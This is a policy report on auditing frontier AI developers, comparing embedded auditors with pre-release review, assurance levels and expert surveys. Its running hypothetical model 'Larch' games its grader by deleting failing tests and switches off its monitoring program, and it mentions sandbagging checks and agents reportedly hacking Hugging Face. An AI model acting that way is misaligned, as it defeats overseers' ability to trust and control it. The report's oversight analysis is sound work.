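This is a convincing case for auditing companies, but only part of it supports resident auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend a mixture of reviews, in which visitors could examine safety culture once or twice a year and software could monitor the settings that change fastest. Resident auditors are most useful for decisions that fall between these extremes, such as whether to resume using Larch after its week-long suspension. An annual visitor would read a tidy account of that decision months later, while a resident auditor could ask about it before the people involved had settled on their account. Brundage and colleagues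 suggest embedded auditors as a "low-tech" way to monitor a company continuously, and cite the supervision of large banks and American nuclear plants as precedents.

### What release deadlines do to a review

Developers often rush to launch. If a launch has to wait for a safety report, staff will finish the report on time even if it is poor, and safety researchers will drop slower, more useful work to help. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams inside companies to narrow their tests or approve a model early to keep a launch on schedule. Outside reviewers face the same deadline and have less information.

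Requiring review only before release can also give a company a reason to delay release. Suppose Larch's developer could use the model internally without review but had to run a month of tests and publish a report before selling it. If Larch were valuable mainly for building its successor, the developer might keep it private and avoid the review. The public would then know least about the most capable models. The rule might also encourage the company's staff to treat a model as safe until its launch.

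A regulator could instead require a report every quarter. The report could cover any unreleased model that was clearly more capable than the company's public ones and that staff had used for longer than a set period. No launch would depend on the report, so there would be less reason to rush it. Requiring a report before a company first used a model internally would make the rush worse, because the company's own engineers would be waiting for the model.

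With quarterly reports, a company might use a model for weeks before anyone outside heard about it, and the regulator would have to rely on results from the previous model in the meantime. That is reasonable while each model is only a little more capable than the last and the company's safety measures could also handle whatever it is likely to train in the next six months. When progress speeds up, old results become a worse guide. Resident auditors could shorten the delay because they could learn about a new model without waiting for the next report.

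A launch deadline gives a company a reason to answer questions promptly. Without one, an auditor may wait weeks for a document. Brundage and colleagues would address this with contracts that set out auditors' rights and provide for rapid, independent mediation when a company disputes a request.

Few people who make these arguments want to abolish release review. METR called it crucial but thought other measures were more neglected. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, proposed testing at several points in a model's life, such as when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks or when a developer gives a released model a new tool. Brundage and colleagues also include release reviews in the mix they propose. Apollo claims that tests of the final checkpoint would have missed recent incidents, which is compatible with keeping those tests for other purposes.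 Axios reported that some evaluators want third-party testing during training and not right before launch, which comes closest to rejecting release as the trigger for testing. A quarterly reporting rule would no longer tie disclosure to release, though developers could still have outsiders test a model before launch.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

A company can let auditors work in its offices and still decide what they see. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose AI Assurance Levels that depend on how much the auditors can check for themselves. The costs are loose estimates, and the dates for the upper levels are based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon after January 2026.

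| Level | Length | Main access | Estimated cost | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; its chain of thought; some internal documents; key staff | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Partial access to the internals of key systems; samples of training logs; safety documents; past incidents; staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
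| 3: high | Several years | Full access to all models; training data; all relevant staff, decisions and internal messages | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and inspections at short notice | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At Level 1, auditors could discover that Larch can write working attack code, or that the company's documents plainly contradict its public policy. But they would largely have to accept what the company told them about training. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Such a conclusion goes out of date quickly, and readers can learn little from it about the company's other models.

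Level 2 auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's tests, check whether the model is deliberately underperforming, and compare what staff tell them with records of past decisions. They also confirm that the model they are examining is the one the company has deployed, which is a limited form of continuous verification. They could uncover carelessness, cherry-picked results and rules that staff ignore. They might well discover that Larch switched off its monitoring program one night in April. But they would miss problems in parts of the company they did not sample, and they would still assume that the company was not actively deceiving them.

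At Level 3, continuous verification becomes central. Auditors may investigate anything, and they review training runs, releases and exceptions to safety rules as these happen. Automated systems monitor changes in model behavior, and a certificate lapses automatically when something important changes. The company must also account for its computing power, so a large secret training run would show up as a gap in the records. Auditors with this access could have objected in February, when Larch's team decided to continue from the flawed checkpoint.

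Level 4 auditors assume that the company may be trying to cheat. Several independently chosen teams check its records, visit its buildings at short notice and take apart samples of its hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn a reward for reporting hidden computing power. Brundage and colleagues have in mind cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, in which neither side would trust the other's claims. They also expect that auditors will eventually have to guard against deception by AI systems.

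The upper levels are difficult because auditors must show that nothing important is missing. An engineer can disable a safety feature in a moment or carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and proving that nobody has done so is much harder than documenting a case in which somebody has. A data diode, which lets information travel in only one direction, could help by continually confirming that a data centre was running an approved model without giving outsiders a way into its computers. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, could let a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but they are not yet efficient enough to use at scale.

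Brundage and colleagues surveyed existing assessments in December 2025 and found them far below this. Most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users, and their assessments were one-off. METR's review of Anthropic's own report on the risk of sabotage by its models was among the first to reach Level 1. Brundage and colleagues recommended Level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They suggested that a leading company could be, for example, one that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art at some point in the previous year.

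The embedded pilots of 2026 don't fit neatly into the scale's levels. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher into OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff, which is more than Level 1 normally involves, but they had only three weeks and assessed a single monitoring system. Apollo's four months at OpenAI are long enough for Level 2, but whether the work reaches that level will depend on how much Apollo can verify without relying on OpenAI's account.

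### Finding auditors and protecting secrets

Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. An audit costing $5 million a year would add about 0.15% to the AI spending of a developer that only just meets the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold.

People are harder to find. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said of METR's team at Anthropic, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, rotating staff and decades of practice. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with the volume of documents that employee-level access gives them, though he would still rather have them than not. His objection is strong against any claim that a small team can vouch for a whole company, but weaker against a team that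 aims to answer a few narrow questions, as Apollo plans to do at OpenAI.

Brundage and colleagues would stretch the supply of auditors by having a lead auditor take responsibility for each audit and hire specialists in fields such as biosecurity. They also want to train academic researchers to do some of the work, and to automate what they can. Auditors would also need legal protection, since a small organisation that feared a lawsuit over an honest but damaging report might turn down the riskiest companies. Some tests require expensive materials. One evaluator told Axios that to test certain hacking skills responsibly, his team would have to compete with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy details of unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each.

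Release review draws on the same experts as auditing inside companies. An expert who spends four months inside OpenAI has less time to test another company's model before it launches. A government could support both designs and still have to choose which to staff first.

AI companies also worry that evaluators will take secrets to their rivals, CNA reports. The worry is reasonable, since organisations such as METR work with several competitors. To guard against this in the July pilot, OpenAI had someone accompany the two researchers and gave them devices that never left the premises. Brundage and colleagues point to similar arrangements in corporate takeovers, where a "clean team" can read confidential material but takes no part in decisions that the material might improperly influence. Companies could also divide sensitive information among several auditors, so that none had all of it. Developers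 have tried software that lets an auditor test a model while both sides keep their secrets, but only on small systems not in production.

Secrecy after an audit limits what the public can learn from it. OpenAI received a 61-page report on the July pilot, but METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what had been removed, though CNA reports that they expect more transparency in future. Apollo Research argues that an independent third party can review sensitive material and report only its conclusion, which supports the developer's claims without exposing its secrets. This works only if readers trust the auditor and know what it could not check.

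### What auditors can change without blocking power

An auditor without blocking power may discover that a company is taking a serious risk and be unable to stop it. Often the company will fix the problem anyway. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that British and American government testers found and developers fixed before release. According to CNA, OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every flaw they found that affected its working safeguards, though the two groups had not verified the repairs. A company has its own reasons to repair such faults, but it would have much less reason to accept a recommendation that it stop using its best model for three months.

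Brundage and colleagues don't expect auditing to replace regulation. They note that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards and mostly require a company to have some policy, so an audit might show only that a company follows a weak one. They propose that the full report go to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and that auditors draw unfavourable conclusions if a company refuses access without good reason. They also hope that customers, investors and insurers will prefer audited companies, and they want governments to demand audits before buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

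Much of this pressure depends on the company having something to sell, which is a problem because the case for embedded auditors starts from the danger of models that nobody can buy. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some developers, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not prioritize outside customers. A bad report would cost such a company few sales, so its auditors would need someone with legal authority to turn to. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers' assessors turn to the Secretary of Commerce.

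## What expert surveys from 2023 to 2026 asked and found

In at least five surveys between 2023 and 2026, researchers asked experts about outside oversight of AI developers or a closely related topic. Experts very strongly supported having outsiders test a model before release. There is much less evidence on their views of auditors inside the company, mostly because researchers hardly asked about them. None of the five surveys required experts to choose between the two designs.

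### Who answered which question

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) is the oldest of the surveys and the most relevant. Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI and six co-authors asked what "AGI labs" should do. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. The labs were OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which say they want to build AGI, plus Microsoft and Meta. The researchers emailed 92 people they considered leading experts, and 51 (55%) answered between 26 April and 8 May 2023.

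About half of the 51 respondents worked at AI labs, so the results include people the rules would apply to. But the results may lean heavily towards Google DeepMind. Of the 33 respondents who agreed to be named, 11 worked there, one worked at Anthropic and none listed OpenAI as an employer.

In August 2024, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues asked specialists which measures would reduce risk, for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024). They wanted to inform the rules the EU was then writing for general-purpose models. They approached 303 specialists in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democracy, weapons of mass destruction and discrimination. Of these, 76 completed the questionnaire and another 29 started but did not finish it. Only six of the 76 worked in industry, so the results are a poor guide to what companies consider practical.

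A larger survey went out that autumn, and its results appeared in August 2025. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked how to set thresholds, the points beyond which an AI system needs extra safeguards. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and OECD.AI, the OECD's AI policy arm. They invited 379 people, mostly from the OECD's network of experts, and 166 took part. Nearly a quarter of those who gave their sector worked for governments or other public bodies.

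Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran the only Delphi study among the five, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in late 2025. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks over three rounds. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the work and reviewed its design, but had no say in the analysis.

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent survey, which national security practitioners answered between 30 April and 15 July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute. The institute sent 350 invitations to its professional contacts and people they suggested, offering $150 for a completed questionnaire, and 111 people completed one. Of the respondents, 87% were working for the US government or had done so in the past. The survey ended six days before OpenAI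 disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, so the answers don't reflect that incident.

These groups are not independent. Jessica Newman of UC Berkeley and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge answered the 2023 survey and co-wrote the Delphi study, as did Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who led the national security survey. Many of the Delphi study's authors also took part in it as experts. The Future of Life Institute employed three of the six people behind the 2024 survey of risk measures and supported the one in 2026. The institute hosts a public call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be built safely. These connections don't make the answers wrong, but five surveys by unconnected teams, with entirely separate respondents, would be stronger evidence.

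### Support for testing before release

The 2023 survey's statement about outside review was "AGI labs should commission third-party model audits before deploying powerful models." Of the 51 respondents, 43 strongly agreed, 7 somewhat agreed and 1 somewhat disagreed, so 98% agreed.

Six other statements in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* also reached 98%, but only one of them required outsiders. It concerned external red teams, groups who attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. The highest-rated of all 50 statements was that labs should "take extensive measures to identify, analyze, and evaluate risks" before they deploy powerful models. Forty-seven people strongly agreed with this statement, which a company could follow fully using only its own staff.

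Even the audit statement commits its supporters to rather little. It does not specify how long the auditors get, what they may see or what happens if they find something alarming. A lab that "commissions" an audit would presumably also choose the auditor. Someone who wanted outsiders to examine Larch, the model that learned to delete failing tests, for two weeks before launch could strongly agree with the statement. So could someone who wanted a federal agency to keep Larch off the market until it stopped deleting them.

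The researchers suspected that such abstract wording had raised agreement. They called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to learn which practices had broad support before anybody worked out the details. That is a reasonable aim, but the 98% agreement can't settle the dispute between the two designs, which is largely about details.

Two other statements came closer to a power to block releases. 92% of respondents agreed that labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", although the lab itself would do the pausing. Only 73% agreed, and only a quarter strongly, that labs should notify an appropriate state actor before deploying a powerful model. Telling a government about a release is a much smaller step than letting it forbid one, so support in 2023 for the kind of regime Amodei now wants may have been far below 98%. Respondents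 may also have hesitated because the statement did not specify which part of which government the lab should notify.

Uuk and colleagues described the audit in more detail. Governments or independent auditors would assess a model's safety before deployment and could fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples. Respondents rated how far they agreed that this would effectively reduce each of four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% depending on the risk, and 98% of respondents thought such audits were technically feasible.

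The 2023 researchers asked what labs should do, while Uuk and colleagues asked what would work against a particular risk, so the fall from 98% to these figures doesn't show a loss of enthusiasm. An expert can want every powerful model audited and still doubt that auditors will do much about biased answers. The 2024 respondents also had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised it. Several objected that these were big "ifs". Nobody asked them about cost, so agreeing that a measure would work did not mean recommending that it be adopted.

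Here too, the auditors would judge the model's safety or contribute to a judgement, but would have no veto. Uuk and colleagues also included a stronger measure, "intolerable risk thresholds". A regulator or standards body would set a threshold, and a company whose model crossed it would have to halt development and deployment immediately. Between 51% and 78% of respondents agreed that this would reduce the four risks. Support for a compulsory stop was therefore somewhat lower than for an audit, even though the survey assumed a competent regulator.

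### Support for checks on training and on the company

None of the 50 statements in the 2023 survey described outsiders working inside a lab. Several covered things that auditors inside a lab would examine, but respondents generally supported these less strongly than tests before release. The averages in the table below are on a scale from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree").

| Practice | People who answered | Agree | Strongly agree | Average, labs | Average, academia | Average, civil society |
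|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party model audits before deployment | 51 | 98% | 84% | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
| Risk assessment before training | 51 | 94% | 78% | 1.56 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Pausing development of dangerous models | 51 | 92% | 75% | 1.36 | 1.91 | 1.91 |
| Internal audit team | 51 | 86% | 51% | 1.12 | 1.73 | 1.36 |
| Third-party governance audits | 37 | 86% | 46% | 1.30 | 1.57 | 1.20 |
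| Registering large training runs with a state actor | 51 | 78% | 37% | 0.87 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Treating internal deployments like external ones | 36 | 78% | 28% | 1.10 | 1.17 | 0.50 |
| Notifying a state actor before deployment | 51 | 73% | 25% | 0.55 | 1.45 | 1.00 |

Unlike embedded auditors, the members of the internal audit team would be employees. The statement describes a team that is independent of senior management, reports directly to the board and checks how well the lab manages risk. Such a team might have all the access that METR or Apollo Research would want, but it would depend on the company for its salaries, and the public might never learn what it found. The 86% who agreed therefore accepted that somebody should examine the company from within, but not necessarily somebody independent of it.

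The 2023 survey also asked whether labs should "commission third-party audits of their governance structures". Thirty-two of the 37 people who answered agreed, and 14 others skipped the statement, which was one of 20 optional ones. This is probably the closest the survey comes to asking about embedded auditing, but a governance auditor could spend a week reading the company's rules and interviewing its directors without ever seeing a training record. The researchers guessed that support was lower than for model audits because fewer people had heard of governance audits.

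Of the 51 respondents, 48 agreed that labs should assess the risks before they train a powerful model. Again, the lab could do this alone. Most respondents (78%) also agreed that labs should register large training runs in advance, which would at least let a government know that a run was coming. Neither practice would have caught the flawed grader that led Larch to delete tests, because the flaw appeared only once training had begun.

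The more specific statement about internal use was that labs should treat internal deployments, such as using a model to write code, "similarly to external deployments" and assess the risks beforehand. Larch's developer would have had to do such an assessment in April, before it used the model on the company's own code. Of the 36 people who answered, 28 agreed, but only ten of them strongly, and the statement ranked 45th out of 50 by average agreement. So most of these experts already accepted the principle behind METR's later warning about unreleased models. Nobody asked why their support wasn't stronger. Some may have thought the danger slight in 2023, and others may have objected to a formal assessment every time an engineer tried a new model.

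Respondents also suggested 50 practices that were not on the list. One was to evaluate models during training and stop any run that looked risky. Another was for labs to track and report how well their models could automate AI research. Nobody proposed placing outsiders inside a lab. On 5 May 2023, 21 invitees attended a workshop held by the researchers. Participants suggested that a third party could check whether labs follow agreed practices. They also asked how outsiders could examine models without exposing sensitive information, a question that the embedded pilots of 2026 also had to address.

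### Differences between lab staff and everyone else

Lab staff, academics and people from civil society supported third-party model audits almost equally. They differed more over practices that would give somebody else a say in a lab's decisions. Lab staff were less supportive than academics of internal audit teams, pausing development, registering training runs and especially notifying a state actor before deployment. But they were much more supportive than the other two groups of letting researchers from rival labs examine a model before release, with an average score of 1.22, against 0.33 in academia and 0.17 in civil society.

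The evidence is too weak to show that lab staff welcome scrutiny by peers and resist scrutiny by the state. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between sectors on any single statement, and the breakdown by sector includes only 11 academics and 11 people from civil society. In a group of 11, one person changing their answer from "strongly agree" to "neither agree nor disagree" lowers the average by 0.18.

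The researchers did report a significant difference across all 50 statements combined. Lab staff averaged 1.54, compared with 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia, which the researchers took as a sign that people closer to the technology endorse safety practices more. This finding is shaky. The paper's averages for individual statements have a mean of about 1.42 for labs, 1.45 for academia and 1.34 for civil society, which puts academia slightly ahead. The two calculations may have grouped people differently, since the discussion mentions 13 academics and the breakdown has 11. The significance test also appears to treat up to 50 ratings from one person as if each came from a different person, which makes a chance difference look more reliable than it is.

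### Choosing ten measures out of 27

In 2023, an average of 85% of respondents agreed with each statement and fewer than 5% disagreed. Uuk and colleagues added a harder question by asking each expert, after rating the 27 measures, to pick the combination of ten that would do most to reduce systemic risk.

This comes closer to a real choice because respondents could list only ten of the 27 measures, even if they thought all of them effective. Almost two-thirds listed third-party audits before deployment. If everyone had picked ten measures at random, each measure would have appeared on about 37% of the lists. Several other measures that Uuk and colleagues recommend, including risk assessments before deployment, appeared on more than 40% of the lists, which could be only slightly better than chance.

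The result is good evidence that these experts would keep release audits if they had to drop most other measures. It can't show that they prefer them to embedded auditing, which was not among the 27. Three measures covered parts of it:

- Outside firms would assess how a company runs its own tests for dangerous capabilities, and would try to find faults in them. Between 63% and 83% agreed that this would work. The assessment would examine the company's methods as well as its model, but it would take place before deployment and need not involve a long stay.
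- Vetted outside researchers would get advanced access, which could include a model's internals and its training data. They would have no right to question staff or read incident reports.
- Companies would adopt stricter governance, with board risk committees, ethics boards and internal audit teams. Between 59% and 79% thought this would work, but the people doing the checking would mostly be the company's own.

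Advanced access for researchers ranked lower in the lists of ten than in the separate ratings. This is probably in part because experts saw an overlap. The release audits on offer already included technical access, so experts who had picked those could leave out researcher access to free a place on their list. A less likely explanation is that experts care less about deep access when space is limited. Uuk and colleagues also warn that some of these shifts may be due to inconsistent answers in a long and tiring questionnaire.

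Each expert also had ten places, enough to include both release audits and embedded auditors, if both had been available, and still have eight left.

Respondents favoured release audits but had doubts about them. Some pointed out that evaluators have no standard methods, so two competent auditors might test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. Others thought audits were worth little unless the auditors were truly independent and knew the subject. Some said that audits alone would not be enough to deal with complex or long-term risks, and that auditors would struggle to spot bias or harms that build up slowly. Several worried that, in companies' own risk assessments, staff who want to launch a product will tend to find it safe, and others doubted that anyone can foresee the dangers of a technology that changes so fast. Uuk and colleagues drew these points from about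 120 pages of comments and mostly give no counts, so it is hard to tell how many people shared each one.

Most of these doubts apply equally to embedded auditors. They would still lack a standard method, and working inside the company may make it harder for them to stay independent. A longer stay could help with problems that develop slowly inside the company, such as a behavior that a model acquires over months of training. It would help less with slow damage to democratic debate, which happens among the public after release. Addressing that damage requires ongoing monitoring of how people use the model.

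A few respondents asked for oversight that goes deeper or lasts longer than a release audit. They suggested giving government evaluators access to the inner workings of models, monitoring models in real time, and setting up a government-run safety research body, paid for by labs, that could impose safeguards on the most capable models. Other respondents had no chance to rate these individual suggestions.

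### When to check a model and who should do it

The thresholds survey is the only one of the five in which experts rated different times for checking a model. Schuett and colleagues asked when someone should evaluate whether an AI system has crossed a threshold and offered six answers: before training, during training, before deployment, after deployment, whenever a new version comes out, and at regular intervals. About 117 people rated each answer. The results chart, which appears to be sorted by agreement, lists "before deployment" first, "in regular intervals" second, and the two answers about training last.

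Respondents rated each time separately, so the same person could strongly favour a check before deployment and another during training. The ratings therefore don't necessarily show a preference for release review over other checks. The question was also about thresholds, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. A half-trained model may not yet have that ability, which is a good reason to test for it later but has no bearing on whether an outsider should look at how the company trains the model. The support for regular checks is perhaps more interesting, because such checks don't depend on a release date and would fit the quarterly reports that some people want instead of release review.

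Experts also rated who should do the verifying, and they appear to have preferred accredited third parties to state actors, and either to the AI companies. A statement that also allowed unaccredited auditors was one of the five most divisive in the survey. These experts might not have welcomed Anthropic's draft bill, which would have let evaluators work without a licence.

The survey's clearest result is that experts didn't want companies to assess themselves, and both designs would satisfy them on that point. Of all 98 statements, they agreed most, on average, that "thresholds should be verifiable by external actors" (1.56 on the same scale from −2 to 2). They agreed almost as strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They disagreed most with the statement that AI companies alone should set them (−1.43).

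Experts were much less sure about when a company should stop development. In 2023, 92% agreed that labs should pause if they detected "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but that statement is close to true by definition, since a capability that doesn't justify a pause isn't sufficiently dangerous. The thresholds survey tied the pause to a defined point, with the statement that capability thresholds should determine whether development pauses. This was the second most divisive of the 98 statements, and 22% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents from private companies were also less willing than others to have companies notify an independent public body after a model crosses a capability threshold, averaging 0.50 compared with 1.33 for everyone else.

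All the survey questions were optional, and the number of answers fell from about 160 at the start to about 115 by the questions on timing and verification. No question asked whether thresholds are a good idea, which may have made people more likely to accept them.

The researchers also held a public consultation with free-form answers, and 45 people responded. When they suggested requirements for systems that cross a threshold, 15 mentioned continuous monitoring and testing, 13 mentioned accountability or legal liability, and five mentioned compulsory third-party evaluation through licensing or certification. Continuous monitoring seems closer to embedded auditing than to release review, but the company could do the monitoring itself. The respondents were also self-selected and included members of the public.

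### Who is responsible and whether testing works

The Delphi study has the largest sample and the most careful method of the five, but it adds the least about the two designs because it did not have experts rate audits, release tests or other forms of oversight. Saeri and colleagues asked experts how likely and severe each risk was, which people and sectors were most vulnerable to it, who was responsible for addressing it and how concerned they were overall.

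The study divided responsibility into three parts: who is able to address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act would let the harm happen. Experts gave the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. These findings support the general case for oversight, because people who create a danger but are largely spared its effects have less reason to be careful. They don't show what kind of oversight to have. If Larch's developer is responsible for the model's bad habit, the developer should fix it, but somebody else may still need to check the fix, before release or much earlier.

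Experts in the study estimated the chance that each of the 24 risks would lead to catastrophe over five years, defined for example as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They gave one estimate for organisations carrying on as they were and another for organisations adopting "pragmatic mitigations". Without the mitigations, 18 risks had a chance above 10%, and only five stayed above that level with them. One of the five was AI with dangerous capabilities, which had stood at 21.5% without the mitigations. So these experts expected safeguards to help a good deal but still leave large risks. They judged the mitigations as a package, so their answers don't show how much of the benefit would come from auditors.

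Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked respondents to rate how effective various approaches would be at reducing catastrophic AI risks, from one ("not effective") to five ("highly effective"). Model testing and evaluation ranked first in both the detailed results, where 74% gave it a four or five, and the summary of the same section, where the figure is 79%. Technical safeguards received 69% in the detailed results and 74% in the summary. The summary figures may be higher because they leave out people who were unsure, which would raise the percentages by about this much. International coordination came last, with 44% in the summary.

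The respondents rated testing and evaluation in general, which a company can do itself and outsiders can do either before release or from inside the company. Their written comments were more specific. When the institute asked about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, a group of respondents pointed to the government's inability to test AI on its own. One wrote that officials cannot "independently verify the behaviors of AI systems" before relying on them for critical military work. Several others feared that without its own experts, the government would have to accept companies' claims without checking them.

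This complaint comes from a customer: an army that wants to test an AI system before using it, to find out whether it works and whether it will do something terrible in a crisis. Such testing resembles release review, except that the buyer does it and the developer can still sell to everyone else. It doesn't cover models that a company doesn't release. Still, a government that built a team of testers for its own purchases could also use them to review models for the public or to work inside the companies.

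Some of the 111 respondents answered extra questions in their own field. Among the 42 who took the cybersecurity section, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach advanced hacking capabilities. Oversight would then depend on what a model can do, whether or not its developer releases it, so the result fits Amodei's newer plan better than it fits a check at launch. The result does not show who would do the overseeing.

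The same group also chose what they considered the most effective form of regulation for AI's cyber risks. Some 93% favoured a standard of some kind, but they disagreed about which. A mix of federal and sector rules got 36%, rules for each sector 31%, and compulsory federal requirements across all sectors 26%. The 98% who wanted third-party audits in 2023 could easily divide too if asked to choose among the possible forms of audit.

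*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's announcement of its survey, led with the finding that a majority of national security experts put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate. Only 56 of the 111 respondents gave a definite answer to both of the relevant questions, and the majority was about 34 of those 56. This suggests support for stronger safeguards among those willing to put a number on the risk. On speed versus safety in general, 38% of respondents wanted an even balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed.

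One question in the survey asked respondents to divide 100 points among six areas of technology that the government might fund, such as biotechnology and robotics combined with AI. They gave software and cybersecurity 22 points on average and spread the rest fairly evenly. A future survey could use the same format to compare the two oversight designs, by asking experts to divide 100 expert auditors between release reviews and teams inside the companies. Respondents who support both designs would then have to show how much of each they want.

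### The five surveys compared

| Survey | Run or funded by | Dates of answers | Invited and answered | What experts judged | Closest result on review before release | Closest result on auditors inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* | Centre for the Governance of AI | 26 April to 8 May 2023 | 92 invited, 51 answered (55%) | Whether labs should follow each of 50 practices | 98% agreed with third-party model audits before deployment | 86% agreed with third-party governance audits, and 86% with internal audit teams made up of employees |
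| Uuk and colleagues | Researchers at the Future of Life Institute, KU Leuven, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Stanford | August 2024 | 303 invited, 76 answered (25%) | Whether 27 measures would reduce four risks, and the best ten in combination | 62–87% thought third-party audits effective, and almost two-thirds put them in their ten | 63–83% thought outside assessment of a company's testing effective |
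| Schuett and colleagues | Centre for the Governance of AI, OECD.AI and Oxford researchers | September to October 2024 | 379 invited, 166 took part (44%) | 98 statements about thresholds | "Before deployment" appears to be the most popular time for a check | Checks at regular intervals appear to come second, and checks during training near the bottom |
| Saeri and colleagues | Commonwealth Bank of Australia (funder) | Late 2025, in three rounds | 272 took part | Severity of 24 risks, vulnerability and responsibility | Not rated | Not rated |
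| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues | Institute for Security and Technology, with support from the Future of Life Institute | 30 April to 15 July 2026 | 350 invited, 111 answered (32%) | National security risks and uses of AI, and the effectiveness of safeguards | 74% or 79% rated testing and evaluation effective, with no time or tester specified | Not rated |

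## What open letters and company pledges committed their signers to

People who write open letters, unlike survey respondents, choose their own subject, yet embedded auditing hardly appears in the best-known letters before September 2026. Then, within three weeks, several chief executives backed it and more than 100 researchers and evaluators set out conditions for it. In the same period, six companies signed a White House accord that committed them to outside auditors but not to giving those auditors any particular access.

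### Independent testing and tools for auditors, 2024 and 2025

A letter of March 2024 concerned people who have no arrangement with a developer. Shayne Longpre of MIT, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and six other researchers announced it in a post for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. The terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other companies often prohibited tests that safety researchers wanted to run, such as trying to get a chatbot past its safeguards. A company could close the account of anyone who tried, or sue them. The eight researchers thought the legal threat was real, partly because OpenAI, in trying to get a lawsuit by The New York Times dismissed, had alleged that the newspaper's research into its model was hacking.

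The signers, who included researchers, practitioners and advocates, asked companies for two voluntary promises. Under a "legal safe harbor", a company would not sue anyone over good-faith research that followed the accepted rules for reporting security flaws. Under a "technical safe harbor", the company would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Independent third parties could help companies tell honest testers from malicious ones. OpenAI had already widened its protections in response to an early draft.

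The letter dealt with models already in public use, so it supports neither review before release nor auditors inside the company. Independent testers of such models usually see only what any customer sees, but they choose their own questions and can publish without a company's approval. Longpre and his co-authors complained that only a small group of researchers, picked by the companies, had legal permission to evaluate the models. The complaint applies to both kinds of oversight wherever they are voluntary, because the developer then decides which outsiders to let in.

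A year later, a much more international group discussed audits as a research problem. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore on 26 April 2025 to agree on priorities for technical safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. A planning committee drafted the resulting paper, *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and participants commented on the draft over several rounds.

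One of the document's three aims for research on risk assessment is to build "enablers for third-party audits", meaning secure infrastructure on which an auditor could test a model thoroughly without exposing the developer's intellectual property or making the model easier to steal. The contributors also wanted research on how to build audits into decisions. Such research is useful to anyone who audits AI, before release or at any other time. The contributors agreed that scientists should develop better tools for auditors, but Song and colleagues excluded policy research from the document's scope, so it does not address whether companies should have to admit auditors.

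### The July 2026 letter on the pace of development

"Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, has far more signatures than any other statement here, but it doesn't address the choice between review before release and auditors inside the company. Its signers asked Washington to back international work on "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described the tools as something to use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

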